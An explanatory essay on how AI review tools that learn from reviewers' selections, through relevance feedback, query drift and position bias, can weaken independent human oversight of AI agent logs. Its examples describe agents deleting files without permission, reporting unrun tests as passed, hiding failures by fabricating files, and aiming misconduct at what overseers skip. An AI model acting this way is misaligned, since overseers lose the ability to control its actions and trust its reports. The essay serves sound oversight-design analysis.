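# How AI research tools that learn from reviewers' choices affect independent oversight

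## What an adaptive assistant does and what an independent check requires

Human oversight of AI means monitoring what AI systems do and stepping in when they cause harm or are about to. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe it as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people. In their account, it succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe. Much of the work is reading. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, leaves a log of its reasoning and actions, and there are soon more logs than any staff can read. Lawyers and intelligence analysts have long had the same problem with their files, and they rely on software to find, rank or summarise material.

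Some of this software changes with use, treating what a reviewer opens, labels, accepts or dismisses as a sign of what to show next. We call such software an "adaptive assistant" and any choice it can record a "selection". Gaube and colleagues count supporting software as part of the oversight, alongside the human overseer. So if the software fails, the check has failed, even when the reviewer made no mistake with the material on the screen.

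### The loop

Suppose a reviewer must find misconduct in 10,000 agent logs but has time to read only 1,000. Checking everything can go badly even on a small scale. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. A random sample of 1,000 logs would contain only about a tenth of the misconduct, so the reviewer uses a ranking to choose which logs to read.

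The tool starts by ranking the logs in some initial order, perhaps by resemblance to known cases. The reviewer reads the top hundred and marks twelve as serious. In ten of them the agent deleted files it had no permission to touch, and in two it reported tests as passed that it had never run. The tool then gives more weight to features common to the marked logs, so delete commands now count for a lot and the wording of test reports for a little. The next hundred logs contain more deletion cases, so the reviewer marks more of them, and the weight on delete commands rises again. After a few rounds, a log with a faked test may rank 4,000th, though the reviewer never decided that faked tests matter less. The ten-to-two split may have come from the initial order rather than from how common each problem is in the collection.

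Engineers call this a feedback loop, meaning that a system's output returns as its input. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort such loops by where the output comes back in. Two of their types fit the log reviewer. In one, the system's own decisions determine which data it will later train on, as when a hiring algorithm gets data on the skills of only the people the firm hired. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, defines this type in nearly the same way. Here, a log gets a label only if someone opens it, which depends on its rank. In the other type, the output changes the person, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions. Someone who has just read sixty deletion cases may start to think of misconduct as deletion.

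Pagan and colleagues conclude that a feedback loop can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias. If the initial ranking had put harmless logs at the top, the reviewer would have dismissed them and the next ranking would have improved. But this process corrects false alarms more readily than missed cases, because the reviewer opens the logs at the top and doesn't see a missed case at place 4,000, so the tool gets no signal that it ranked that case wrongly.

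### What the tool learns, and what it puts out of reach

It is not obvious what the tool learned from the twelve marks. It may have learned the reviewer's assigned topic, destructive actions. It may have learned a preference, such as one for short logs with a clear summary, which are quicker to judge. Or it may have learned an expectation, if the reviewer already believed that coding agents cause most of the trouble and opened their logs first.

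The tool is meant to learn the reviewer's topic. If it also learns the reviewer's tastes, such as a preference for short, simple logs, recall (the share of all relevant items that a review finds) falls somewhat, because misconduct in long, tangled logs moves down the list. If it learns what the reviewer expects to find, it supplies logs that fit a belief the reviewer was supposed to test. A click could reflect the topic, a taste or an expectation, so click records alone cannot distinguish them. Comparing several reviewers with the same assignment would expose individual tastes, but not a belief that the whole team shares.

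It also matters whether a tool reorders items or hides them. If it only reorders them, a reviewer with time for all 10,000 logs would eventually reach the faked tests, and one with less time can still sort by date or jump to place 4,000. Neither approach works if the tool drops logs below a cutoff score or leaves the one damning step out of a summary. For a reviewer who reads from the top and stops at 1,000, reordering and hiding have the same effect. Looking further down the list may be enough to counter reordering, but the reviewer needs another way to access hidden material.

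### The arithmetic of independence

A check is independent if its mistakes do not come from the thing it checks or from a source it shares with other checks.

The first half of the definition is not met if, for example, the tool ranks logs by the agents' own summaries, because an agent that plays down its misconduct then lowers its own log in the queue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites experiments in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. It also warns that an agent able to predict what an overseer will skip could confine its misbehaviour to that material.

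To see what an independent check requires, suppose two reviewers each see the same 100 serious logs, and each independently overlooks 20. The chance that both overlook a given log is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so together they miss four on average.

Now let both work from a single ranking that leaves 15 of the 100 below the point where they stop. Each reviewer misses those 15 plus a fifth of the other 85, which makes 15 + 17 = 32. Both miss the 15 plus 4% of the 85, which makes 15 + 3.4 = 18.4. Two reviewers who each missed 32% for unrelated reasons, perhaps because they used rankings built in quite different ways, would jointly miss 0.32 × 0.32, or 10.2%. Taken singly, the reviewers in these two arrangements are equally good. Adding more of them widens the gap:

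| Reviewers, each missing 32% | All miss, if misses are unrelated | All miss, if one ranking hides 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 15.7% |
| 10 | about 0.001% | 15.0% |

The shared ranking can still be worth using. Without any tool, two reviewers who each read a random 1,000 of the 10,000 logs would each find a given serious log with probability 0.1 × 0.8, and together they would miss about 85% of the serious logs. The ranking reduces that to 18.4%. However, a second or a tenth reviewer who uses the same ranking cannot catch the 15 serious logs it hides, and if those are all of one kind (every faked test, for instance), the team may never learn that the kind exists.

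### Why agreement counts for less

Suppose reviewers are checking whether a particular serious incident took place, and they never raise false alarms. Two reviewers each have a 32% chance of missing an incident, independently of each other, and both report nothing. That result is about 10 times as likely if there was no incident as if there was one (1 ÷ 0.102). If they use the shared ranking, the ratio is only 5.4 (1 ÷ 0.184). A third independent reviewer who also finds nothing would raise the ratio from 10 to about 30, but a third who uses the shared ranking would raise it only from 5.4 to 6.4, and adding more such reviewers could never raise it above 6.7.

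Philosophers know this ceiling from the study of juries. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that if each juror is more likely right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all judge the same body of evidence. Adding jurors cancels out individual misreadings of that evidence, but it doesn't help if the evidence itself is misleading, for example if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. They prove that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below one.

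They add a test for this kind of dependence. If you knew the defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would infer that the evidence was badly misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit as well. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would not change your expectation about the eleventh. The log reviewers fail this test. Any one of them misses a given serious log 32% of the time, but once ten users of the shared ranking have missed it, the eleventh almost certainly will too.

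Putting reviewers in separate rooms does not solve this problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish opinions that do not influence each other from opinions that are statistically independent. If sunshine makes every juror a little more lenient, their votes are correlated even if they never speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other common causes, including shared concepts and a shared methodology. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that opinions can reasonably be assumed independent only *given* their common causes. In the example with the logs, the reviewers' lapses are independent once the ranking is fixed, so multiplying 20% by 20% is valid only for the 85 visible logs.

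The jury theorems do not apply directly to a search for misconduct, because they concern majority votes, and in such a search a single reviewer who raises the alarm may be enough. But the underlying structure is the same. The facts reach the judges through a common cause, and adding judges cannot correct the errors it introduces.

Agreement between reviewers can also mislead a manager who wants to know how much the team has missed. A standard estimate of the total, which ecologists use to count wildlife, multiplies the numbers the two reviewers found and divides by the number both found. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of 100 logs, the estimate is 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100, which is correct. With the shared ranking, each reviewer finds 68 and both find 54.4, so the estimate is 68 × 68 ÷ 54.4 = 85, which omits the 15 logs that the ranking hid from both reviewers.

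### Reading evidence that a tool has picked

Suppose a reviewer opens ten of 10,000 logs and finds all ten alarming. How those ten were selected determines what the reviewer can conclude about the other 9,990.

Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, discusses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone nets a large fish and takes it as a sign that the pond holds mostly large fish. Then they notice that the holes in the net are too wide to hold a small one. Any fish they caught would have been large, whatever the pond contained, so the catch is not evidence for or against the pond holding mostly large fish.

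The same reasoning applies to the ten logs. Suppose that either 10% or 1% of the collection is alarming. If the ten logs were drawn at random, the chance that all ten are alarming is roughly ten billion times higher at 10% than at 1% (0.1 to the tenth power, against 0.01 to the tenth). If a good tool instead fetched the ten most alarming logs it could find, the reviewer would see the same screen in both cases, because even at 1% there are 100 alarming logs to choose from. The ten logs are still equally strong evidence against those ten agents, but they no longer support a conclusion about the rest of the collection. *Strategic Sample Selection*, an economics paper, makes a parallel point about medical treatment. When the healthiest patients take a treatment, good outcomes are more likely but are weaker evidence that the treatment works.

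Selection can also strengthen an inference. If a tool that is good at finding trouble selects the ten logs it rates worst and all ten are harmless, that is stronger evidence that the collection is harmless than ten harmless logs drawn at random, at least for the kinds of trouble the tool can recognise. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects*, treat selection effects as a matter of degree, asking how much a change in the method of observation affects how well the possible results distinguish between the hypotheses.

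In Kotzen's variation, which is close to the case of the adaptive assistant, a helper who knows what is in the pond picks a wide-holed net if most of the fish are large and a fine one if most are small. Being handed the wide net is then evidence of large fish. Kotzen's rule is therefore to count the method of collection as part of the evidence and ask how probable each hypothesis makes the catch and the method together. An adaptive assistant's method depends partly on the collection and partly on the reviewer's earlier selections. Deletion cases might fill the screen because they are common, which is evidence about the agents, or because the reviewer marked ten of them last week, which mostly reflects the reviewer's own choice. The reviewer needs to know which has happened to apply Kotzen's rule.

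Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what happens to people who do not make the correction. They prove that if even a perfectly logical user states a hypothesis, receives examples chosen to fit it, and treats them as a fair sample, the user grows more confident in that hypothesis, while belief on average across users moves no closer to the truth. They then asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, with a chatbot supplying another example after each guess. The rule was "three even numbers". Of those who saw random examples that obeyed the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who used the chatbot with its ordinary behaviour. The latter group's confidence rose about as much as that of people using a chatbot told to flatter. The sessions lasted about five minutes, and the chatbot made up its examples,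 whereas a review tool would fetch real logs. The experiment therefore supports the claim that selected evidence can lead to misplaced confidence, but it did not test whether a tool that learns from clicks would select evidence in this way.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about adaptive assistants can now be put as an argument:

1. A reviewer's selections reflect what the tool showed and what the reviewer expected, as well as what the collection contains.
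2. The tool amplifies those selections in its next ranking.
3. Reviewers do not look beyond what the tool puts forward.
4. Under these conditions the reviewers' mistakes become shared, or one reviewer's mistakes become self-confirming.

If all four premises hold, the reviewer is no longer an independent check, by the definition above. Each premise could fail. The tool might correct the reviewer's slant instead of amplifying it, or the reviewer might regularly read a random sample of the logs the tool passed over. The second premise has a precedent in text retrieval, where researchers were using searchers' judgements to revise queries decades before the web. They use the term "query drift" for cases where an automatically revised query moves away from the original question.

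Mitchell and colleagues propose a related loop, in which tired overseers approve agents' plans too readily, developers train on the approvals, and the agents get better at winning approval from tired overseers. That loop changes the agents under review, while the one discussed here changes the tool that finds the agents' misconduct, and both could happen at once. Mitchell and colleagues present their loop as a possibility, not a measured effect. No long-run experiment seems to have tested all four premises on people overseeing AI, so the evidence for each premise has to come separately, mostly from fields where people have used such tools for longer.

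Independent checks need to be arranged differently depending on whether a tool learns from the whole team's selections or adapts to each reviewer separately. Pooling the team's selections gives everyone the same blind spot. With separate adaptation, reviewers may have different blind spots and so can still check one another, although each becomes less likely to abandon their first impressions.

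## Search engines: relevance feedback and query drift

The argument's second premise is that a tool amplifies a reviewer's selections in its next ranking. This is easiest to examine in text search, where relevance feedback revises a search using items the searcher has marked as examples of what they want. The technique dates from the mid-1960s, and anyone can work through its classic update rule by hand.

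Relevance feedback is useful because searchers often don't know what words the documents use. A set of Cambridge lecture slides, *Relevance Feedback and Query Expansion* (Cummins, 2017), gives the example of someone who searches for "plane fuel" and misses documents that mention only aircraft, airplanes or jets. To address this problem, *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback* (Salton and Buckley, 1990) recommends treating the first search as a trial run. The searcher marks a few useful results, and the system takes better search terms from them.

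### Rocchio's formula

A search system of this kind turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every term in the vocabulary. The entry is zero if the document lacks the term. Otherwise it grows with how often the term appears in the document and how rare the term is in the collection. The system also turns the query into a vector of the same form. To score a document, it multiplies the query's entry for each term by the document's entry and adds up the products. It then ranks the documents by score.

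Joseph Rocchio's rule for revising the query after the searcher has marked some results is:

new query = α × original query + β × (average of the documents marked relevant) − γ × (average of the documents marked irrelevant)

The weight α sets how much of the original query is kept, β sets how far the query moves towards the approved examples, and γ sets how far it moves away from the rejected ones. Cummins gives the usual values as α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15, so approval counts five times as much as rejection.

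Salton and Buckley report that experience favours keeping the original terms in the revised query. Even then, marking one document as relevant can change the query considerably. In their example, a query weights "retrieval" at 0.7 and "information" at 0.3. The searcher marks one document about information science, and the system averages it with the query. This lowers "retrieval" to 0.45 and raises "information" to 0.55, making "information" the more heavily weighted term.

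### Two kinds of misconduct

Suppose a reviewer of agent logs is looking for misconduct of any kind, and the vocabulary has only three terms: misconduct, tampering and leakage. The query is (1, 0.5, 0.5). A typical tampering log is (0.5, 1, 0) and a typical leakage log is (0.5, 0, 1). Both score 1.0, so the tool ranks them equally.

The reviewer happens to open only tampering logs and marks them relevant. With α = 1, β = 0.75 and no rejections, the query becomes (1.375, 1.25, 0.5). The tampering log now scores 1.94 and the leakage log 1.19, a ratio of 1.63. If the reviewer marks more tampering logs and the tool updates the revised query, the ratio rises to 2.09.

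The table shows further steps of this process and adds a harmless log, (0, 1, 0), in which an agent ran a routine test of a tampering alarm.

| Updates, each applied to the last revised query | Tampering log | Leakage log | Ratio | Harmless log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.19 | 1.63 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 1.38 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 10.38 | 2.88 | 3.61 | 8.00 |

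The leakage log's score rises at every step because it shares the word "misconduct" with the marked logs, but it falls in the ranking because other logs' scores rise more. The harmless log starts with half the leakage log's score and passes it after one update. Because of this query drift, a reviewer who can read only a fixed number of logs will now read some about alarm tests, while the log of a real leak is ranked lower.

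Each update adds five times as much to the tampering log's score as to the leakage log's, so the ratio of the two scores grows toward 5 but never passes it.

The growth stops much earlier if the tool computes every revision from the original query instead of the latest one, a practice known as anchoring. Ten tampering logs of the same form have the same average as one, so the revised query stays at (1.375, 1.25, 0.5) and the ratio stays at 1.63 no matter how many of these logs the reviewer marks.

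Anchoring prevents the slant from compounding but leaves the slant of the first update in place, so the harmless log still outranks the leak, 1.25 to 1.19. Lowering β to 0.5 would put the leak back in front, 1.13 to 1.00. The leak would also move ahead if the reviewer opened the harmless log and marked it irrelevant, which, with γ at 0.15, would lower the log's score to 1.10. As in the earlier example, the tool gets this kind of correction for false alarms but not for missed cases.

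The preference for tampering came from the reviewer's choices, not from Rocchio's rule. If the reviewer had marked one log of each kind, tampering and leakage would still be tied. But the rule also passes on milder imbalances in those choices. If the reviewer marks ten tampering logs and two leakage logs, the same split as in the earlier example of deleted files and faked tests, the ratio is 1.38. The second premise therefore holds for this rule, and the size of the effect depends on how much of the original question each update keeps.

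### Feedback without a reviewer

Few searchers mark results as relevant, so engineers automated that step as well. In pseudo-relevance feedback, the system runs the query, treats the top results as relevant, adds terms from them to the query, and searches again, showing the searcher only the second list of results.

The textbook section *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008) says that the technique "mostly works" but can fail. For example, if someone searches for copper mines and the top few documents are all about mines in Chile, the revised query may drift towards documents about Chile. This happens because the system treats the top documents as if the searcher had approved them. A reviewer who approved whatever came first, an extreme case of position bias, would send an AI research tool the same signal.

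The largest study of when this works was a six-week workshop in the summer of 2003, where 28 people from 12 organisations tested seven leading search systems on 150 topics from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations with known relevant documents. *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* (Harman and Buckley, 2009) reports that pseudo-relevance feedback improved every system's average score by roughly 10 to 20%. The University of Massachusetts system, for example, went from 0.196 to 0.235 on mean average precision, a measure between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant documents come earlier in the list. In the workshop's feedback experiments, that system always gave the original query at least half the total weight.

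The averages combine very different results. Within any one system, feedback worked very well on some topics and made results worse on others. Adding the best number of terms for each topic would have improved results by as much as 30%, but nobody knew how to choose that number in advance.

Harman and Buckley found that feedback tended to help when the documents at the top of the first list stayed near the top of the second. When those documents fell, the researchers suspect that the new search had put too much emphasis on one aspect of the first results, as in the Chile example. The topics that feedback helped least or harmed were also more likely to contain a rare term. Perhaps a rare word already picks out the right documents, and adding common words dilutes the query. This would be a problem for overseers, since unusual words may well be a sign of a new form of misconduct.

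Wrong guesses about relevance explain only part of the problem. In one experiment, researchers removed every irrelevant document from the top results before the systems took terms from them, as if a careful person had checked the list. One system's score rose from 0.226 with ordinary feedback to as much as 0.370. But some relevant documents harmed every system's results, so a reviewer can mark a log correctly and still make the next search worse.

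Some of the gain from 0.226 to 0.370 may also be artificial. A query built to resemble the marked documents will rank those documents first, which doesn't help a searcher who has already read them. Salton and Buckley avoided this problem in their own tests by scoring the revised query only on documents the searcher had not yet seen.

Researchers at the workshop studied 45 topics manually, spending between 11 and 40 hours on each. The systems retrieved different documents, but on any one topic they usually failed for the same reason, and all of them missed the same aspect of the question. This was the workshop's most troubling result for independent checking, because two reviewers using search tools from different makers may still tend to miss the same things. The systems had scored poorly on these 45 topics, so the finding applies to hard searches, which are also the ones where an organisation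 would most want a second reviewer.

### When relevant items come in several kinds

Rocchio's rule averages the marked documents, so it works well when relevant documents resemble one another but badly when they form separate groups with little vocabulary in common. For example, some reports on Myanmar may use only that name, while others use only Burma.

Averaging can favour one group over another or, worse, favour a log that belongs to neither. If we ignore the original query and the reviewer marks one log purely about tampering, (0, 1, 0), and one purely about leakage, (0, 0, 1), the average is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Each marked log scores 0.5 against it. A harmless log into which an agent has pasted the company's security policy mentions both subjects in passing, say (0, 0.6, 0.6), and scores 0.6. The harmless log ranks first even though the reviewer marked equal numbers of both kinds of misconduct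 and made no mistakes.

Keeping two queries solves this. If the tool builds one query from each group and gives every log the higher of its two scores, both marked logs score 1 and the policy text scores 0.6. Research on question answering gives this approach some support. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025) describes a language model trained to write several searches for each question. Moving from one search to two brought the largest improvement, 6.7% on average. Without training, the extra searches could add more noise than useful material.

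However, a tool can build a separate query only for a kind of item that the reviewer has marked or named. If no leakage log has come up and the instructions don't mention leakage, the tool can't build the second query. Lawyers face this problem on a large scale when they use continuous active learning, in which the software retrains after each batch of labels.

### Why people keep using it

Search tools still use relevance feedback because it finds documents that the original query cannot. A log in which an agent "posted the key to a public page" may contain neither "leakage" nor "misconduct" and so score zero on the reviewer's query. Once the reviewer has found one such log some other way and marked it as relevant, the tool can search for "posted", "key" and "public" and find others. Relevance feedback can therefore find more descriptions of one kind of misconduct while ranking other kinds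 lower.

Repeated feedback can also improve a search. Harman (1992), in *Relevance Feedback Revisited*, found multiple rounds highly effective on Cranfield, a classic test collection of about 1,400 documents. Adding as few as 20 well-chosen terms could improve performance by more than 100%. This seems to contradict the table above, where ten rounds of feedback steadily made the results worse. The results probably differ because the relevance marks come from different sources. A test collection has an answer key, fixed in advance, that covers every kind of relevant document. The imaginary reviewer marked only one kind, and a real reviewer's idea of what is relevant may shift with what the tool has shown so far.

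Relevance feedback thus improves results on average, but query drift makes some searches worse. That trade-off may suit a web search company, which serves millions of queries and can accept a few bad ones. An overseer may run only a handful of searches, and drift may affect the most important one. Average performance is a poor measure of that risk, and so are most benchmark scores, which count relevant documents without recording how many different kinds they include.

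### Feedback with language models

Language models can now judge whether a top result is relevant before the system learns from it, and they can write the extra search text themselves.

Otero and Parapar tested the first use in *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2026). A model classified each top result as relevant or not, and the system took new search terms only from the relevant ones. On Robust04, a collection of news articles and similar documents, average precision was 0.183 without feedback, 0.200 with ordinary pseudo-relevance feedback and 0.214 with filtering by the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A smaller model trained specifically to judge relevance reached 0.232. Perfect filtering would have reached 0.275, so the models' mistakes still lowered precision considerably.

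*A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (Jedidi, 2026) compared both uses on 13 search tasks from the BEIR benchmark, ranging from biomedical articles to tweets. It started from BM25, a standard word-matching method, and made the updates using Rocchio's rule with weights of 1 and 0.75. Results were scored with nDCG@20, which is higher when the most relevant documents appear near the top of the first 20 results.

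| Source of the feedback | Average score over 13 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5 |
| Top results, unchecked | 37.3 |
| Top results that a language model accepted | 43.0 |
| Passages that a language model wrote | 44.5 |
| Accepted results and written passages together | 45.2 |

Unchecked feedback raised the score on six of the 13 tasks, lowered it on six and left one unchanged. On financial questions, the score fell from 26.0 to 21.8. With the language model as a filter, scores on all 13 tasks were higher than with plain BM25. The filter therefore appears to have removed most of the task-level harm, though results for individual queries could still have worsened.

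Jedidi's results also show that keeping more weight on the original query limits the harm from bad examples but makes little difference when the examples are good. Some of the tests used dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so a paraphrase can match without sharing any words. One such system scored 40.4 without feedback. Averaging the query with the top eight results, which left the query a ninth of the weight, lowered the score to 32.8. Giving the query 40% of the weight lowered it only to 36.7. When a language model filtered the results first, the two methods scored 41.9 and 42.5.

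Passages written by a language model supply vocabulary that the searcher lacked, but they carry another risk because they are only predictions of what a relevant document looks like. Jedidi suggests that searches using these passages find less diverse documents, because they favour those that resemble the passages. In *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026) counted the added terms that no relevant document supported. One popular method of writing passages added 27.8 such terms per query and another added 57.5.

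Whether this does harm depends on the search engine. On one TREC benchmark, the first of these methods raised BM25's score from 0.506 to 0.632 but lowered the score of SPLADE, a stronger engine, from 0.731 to 0.585. Jedidi's stronger dense system, however, gained from written passages.

Jaiswal and colleagues' own method keeps only terms that appear in the top results or closely match them, among other conditions. This cut the unsupported terms to 4.3 per query, while the quality of the rankings stayed about the same. But if an overseer's top logs all concern tampering, the filter treats "leakage" as unsupported and removes the word that could have led the search to the missing cases.

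A language model can also rewrite the query many times. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2026) found that a few rewrites improved recall on a TREC benchmark, but further ones reduced it, and with 50 the results were worse than with the original query alone. Something similar happens when a system answers a question in stages, writing a new search at each one. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) found that searches strayed further from their intended path at later stages, and the system more often failed to retrieve any of the evidence it needed.

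Venktesh V and colleagues' remedy is to anchor the search to the original query. Their system searches with every rewrite and pools the results. A second model then scores a small batch of documents against the original query alone. Rewrites that led to high-scoring documents gain weight, and these weights determine the next batch. The process repeats until the system reaches its limit of 50 or 100 documents.

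In one case the original query was about the ingredients of Supartz injections, and a rewrite was about what the ingredients were for. The system gave that rewrite little weight, and recall for the query was 0.36, compared with 0.26 for the method the system was improving. Across the queries in another TREC benchmark, recall within the first 50 documents was 0.242 with the original query, 0.224 with five rewrites, and 0.299 when the system learned how much weight to give each rewrite.

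In *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to cope with misleading results. The model wrote several versions of each query and learned from those that improved the search most. This training requires questions whose relevant documents are already known, and an organisation looking for new forms of misconduct has no such questions. The survey *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing methods reduce drift in different ways but none eliminates it.

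The experiments by Otero and Parapar, Jedidi, and Venktesh V and colleagues also leave out the part of the loop that matters most for an adaptive assistant, because a model supplied the judgements and every search started afresh from a written query. An assistant that carries over its revised estimate of the reviewer's interests from week to week is closer to the repeated updates in the table of tampering and leakage scores, unless its designers make it return to the original assignment.

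It then matters how fully someone has written down that assignment. Otero and Parapar also tested Llama with a full description of what counted as relevant, in addition to the short title it had used before. Average precision rose by another 11 to 23% on the three collections that had such descriptions, and far fewer queries ended up worse than before. A reviewer could similarly state that misconduct includes leaks, faked tests and anything else the agents were told not to do. This would give the model a basis for accepting a leakage log among the top results, but it would still judge only the documents that the first search ranked highly enough to be passed to it.

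## Web searchers and fingerprint examiners: choices that follow the ranking

Rocchio's rule treats every mark as a judgement of the document itself, but according to the argument's first premise, a selection also reflects what the tool showed. The best-studied reason is position bias, the tendency to choose an item because of its place in a list. Researchers have measured it in students searching the web and in professional fingerprint examiners by secretly changing the order of a list and seeing whether people's choices changed too.

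### What a click measures

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded the eye movements of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. In the first phase, which yielded usable recordings of 29 students, Google's results appeared in their normal order. In the second phase, which yielded usable recordings of 16, six students saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page of results in reverse order. None of the 16 suspected any change to the results.

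The students looked at the descriptions of the first and second results almost equally often, but they clicked the first far more often. This might only be because Google usually puts the better result first, so the researchers had other people judge which descriptions looked more promising. The table shows counts from the second phase for cases where a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

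| Order on the page | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Even when the second result was better, students chose the first more often, 15 times to 9. Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias", because the students seem to have taken a high ranking as a sign of quality. The numbers are small, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap as wide as 19 of 20 versus 2 of 7.

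The clicks still depended partly on the quality of the results. The second result got 2 of 36 single clicks when it was worse and 9 of 24 when it was better. On the reversed pages, students also looked at more results, and the average position of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03. So the third premise, that reviewers do not look beyond what the tool puts forward, was only partly true of these students.

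Searchers also clicked on less relevant results when the page order was reversed. Among clicks on the top five positions, the chosen results had an average rank of 3.27 in the judges' ordering, compared with 2.67 otherwise. A log reviewer who behaved the same way would mark a log as serious in a batch of mostly minor ones but pass over an equally bad log in a batch with many serious ones.

The researchers therefore advise against reading a click as an endorsement, and instead compare the clicked result with the ones the searcher passed over. If someone clicks the third of seven results and skips the second, they probably saw the second and thought the third looked better, because people mostly read downwards. In the first phase, such inferences agreed with a judge's preference 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for agreement between two judges. The method did about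 as well on reversed pages, at 83.0%. A 2007 follow-up, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, found that such comparisons also hold between results from successive rewordings of a search.

If a tool instead infers that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it, it tends to confirm the existing order. Someone who blindly clicked the first result every time would still seem to judge correctly 62.4% of the time, because Google's order was mostly right.

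An adaptive assistant could be designed to learn only from cases where the reviewer skips one log and opens a lower one. It would then learn nothing when the reviewer opened the top log, so a log's high rank could not raise it further. But the assistant would also learn nothing about logs below the last one opened. When students clicked the top search result, they had already looked at the sixth only 4.3% of the time. A reviewer with a confirmation bias towards deletion cases would also still skip faked tests, wherever they were ranked.

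### Dividing by the chance of a look

Engineers can also keep the raw click counts and correct them for attention. The simplest model of position bias is:

chance of a click = chance that the reader looks × chance of a click after a look

Only the second factor depends on the item. Inverse propensity weighting recovers that factor by dividing the clicks on an item by its "propensity", here the chance that the reader looked at it.

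Suppose a tool shows two kinds of log 100 times each. It puts the first kind at a position in the ranking that reviewers examine 90% of the time, and they open it 45 times. It puts the second kind at a position they examine 9% of the time, and they open it 4.5 times on average. Reviewers open the first kind ten times as often, but dividing each count by the share of the time they examine that position gives 50 for both (45 ÷ 0.9 and 4.5 ÷ 0.09). Reviewers who look at either kind open it half the time, so the two are equally appealing.

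The corrected figure for the second kind is much less certain. By the usual formula for random variation, the first estimate would typically be off by about 5 or 6, and the second by about 23 because each click at the rarely examined place counts as eleven. A web search company can reduce this error by waiting for millions of clicks. But a team of overseers usually reads each log only once or twice, so its tool would have to pool selections from many logs with similar features, and there may not be enough of these for a rare kind of misconduct.

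The model also leaves out trust bias. The Cornell students looked at the top two results about equally but still favoured the first, so dividing by the chance of a look would leave most of that preference uncorrected. If reviewers open an equally appealing log 60% of the times they look at it in the top position, the count becomes 54 and the corrected figure 60, not 50. Engineers would need to estimate separately how much a high position increases the chance that reviewers open a log they have looked at.

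The correction fails for items that nobody sees. A log below the point where the reviewer stops has no clicks and no chance of being seen, so its estimated appeal is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Any level of appeal would fit the data. Engineers could assume a 1% chance that the reviewer saw the log to avoid dividing by zero, but the estimate would then be 0 ÷ 0.01 = 0, and the tool would treat an unseen log as a rejected one.

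The correction works only if the reviewer has some chance of seeing each log. Suppose the tool shows the reviewer a random 1% of the logs it would otherwise hide, and counts each one the reviewer selects 100 times. The estimate is then right on average. But in the earlier example the ranking hid 15 serious logs, and a 1% sample would miss all of them about six times in seven. An overseer who wants to find those logs, as well as train an unbiased tool, has to read a larger sample.

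### Whether experts resist

Fingerprint examiners also work from ranked lists, but they have more at stake than the Cornell students did and are trained to judge the results. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares a print from a crime scene with millions of prints on file and lists the most similar ones. An examiner then decides whether any of them came from the same finger. The American Association for the Advancement of Science stresses in a report on fingerprint evidence (AAAS (2017)) that these systems were designed only to search, not to decide whether two prints match.

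The correct print is often missing from the part of the list that examiners read. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, summarised blind tests, in which a laboratory plants test prints among real cases. The correct source was among the top ten results only 41.7% of the time. The rest of the time, an examiner who read only those ten could not have found the source, however carefully they compared the prints.

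Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested what examiners do when the match is on the list. They gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework. The journal version, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), reports 55,200 comparisons, which works out at 15 candidates per list and 160 lists per examiner. In the lists that contained the matching print, the researchers moved it to the very top, near the top, near the bottom or the very bottom.

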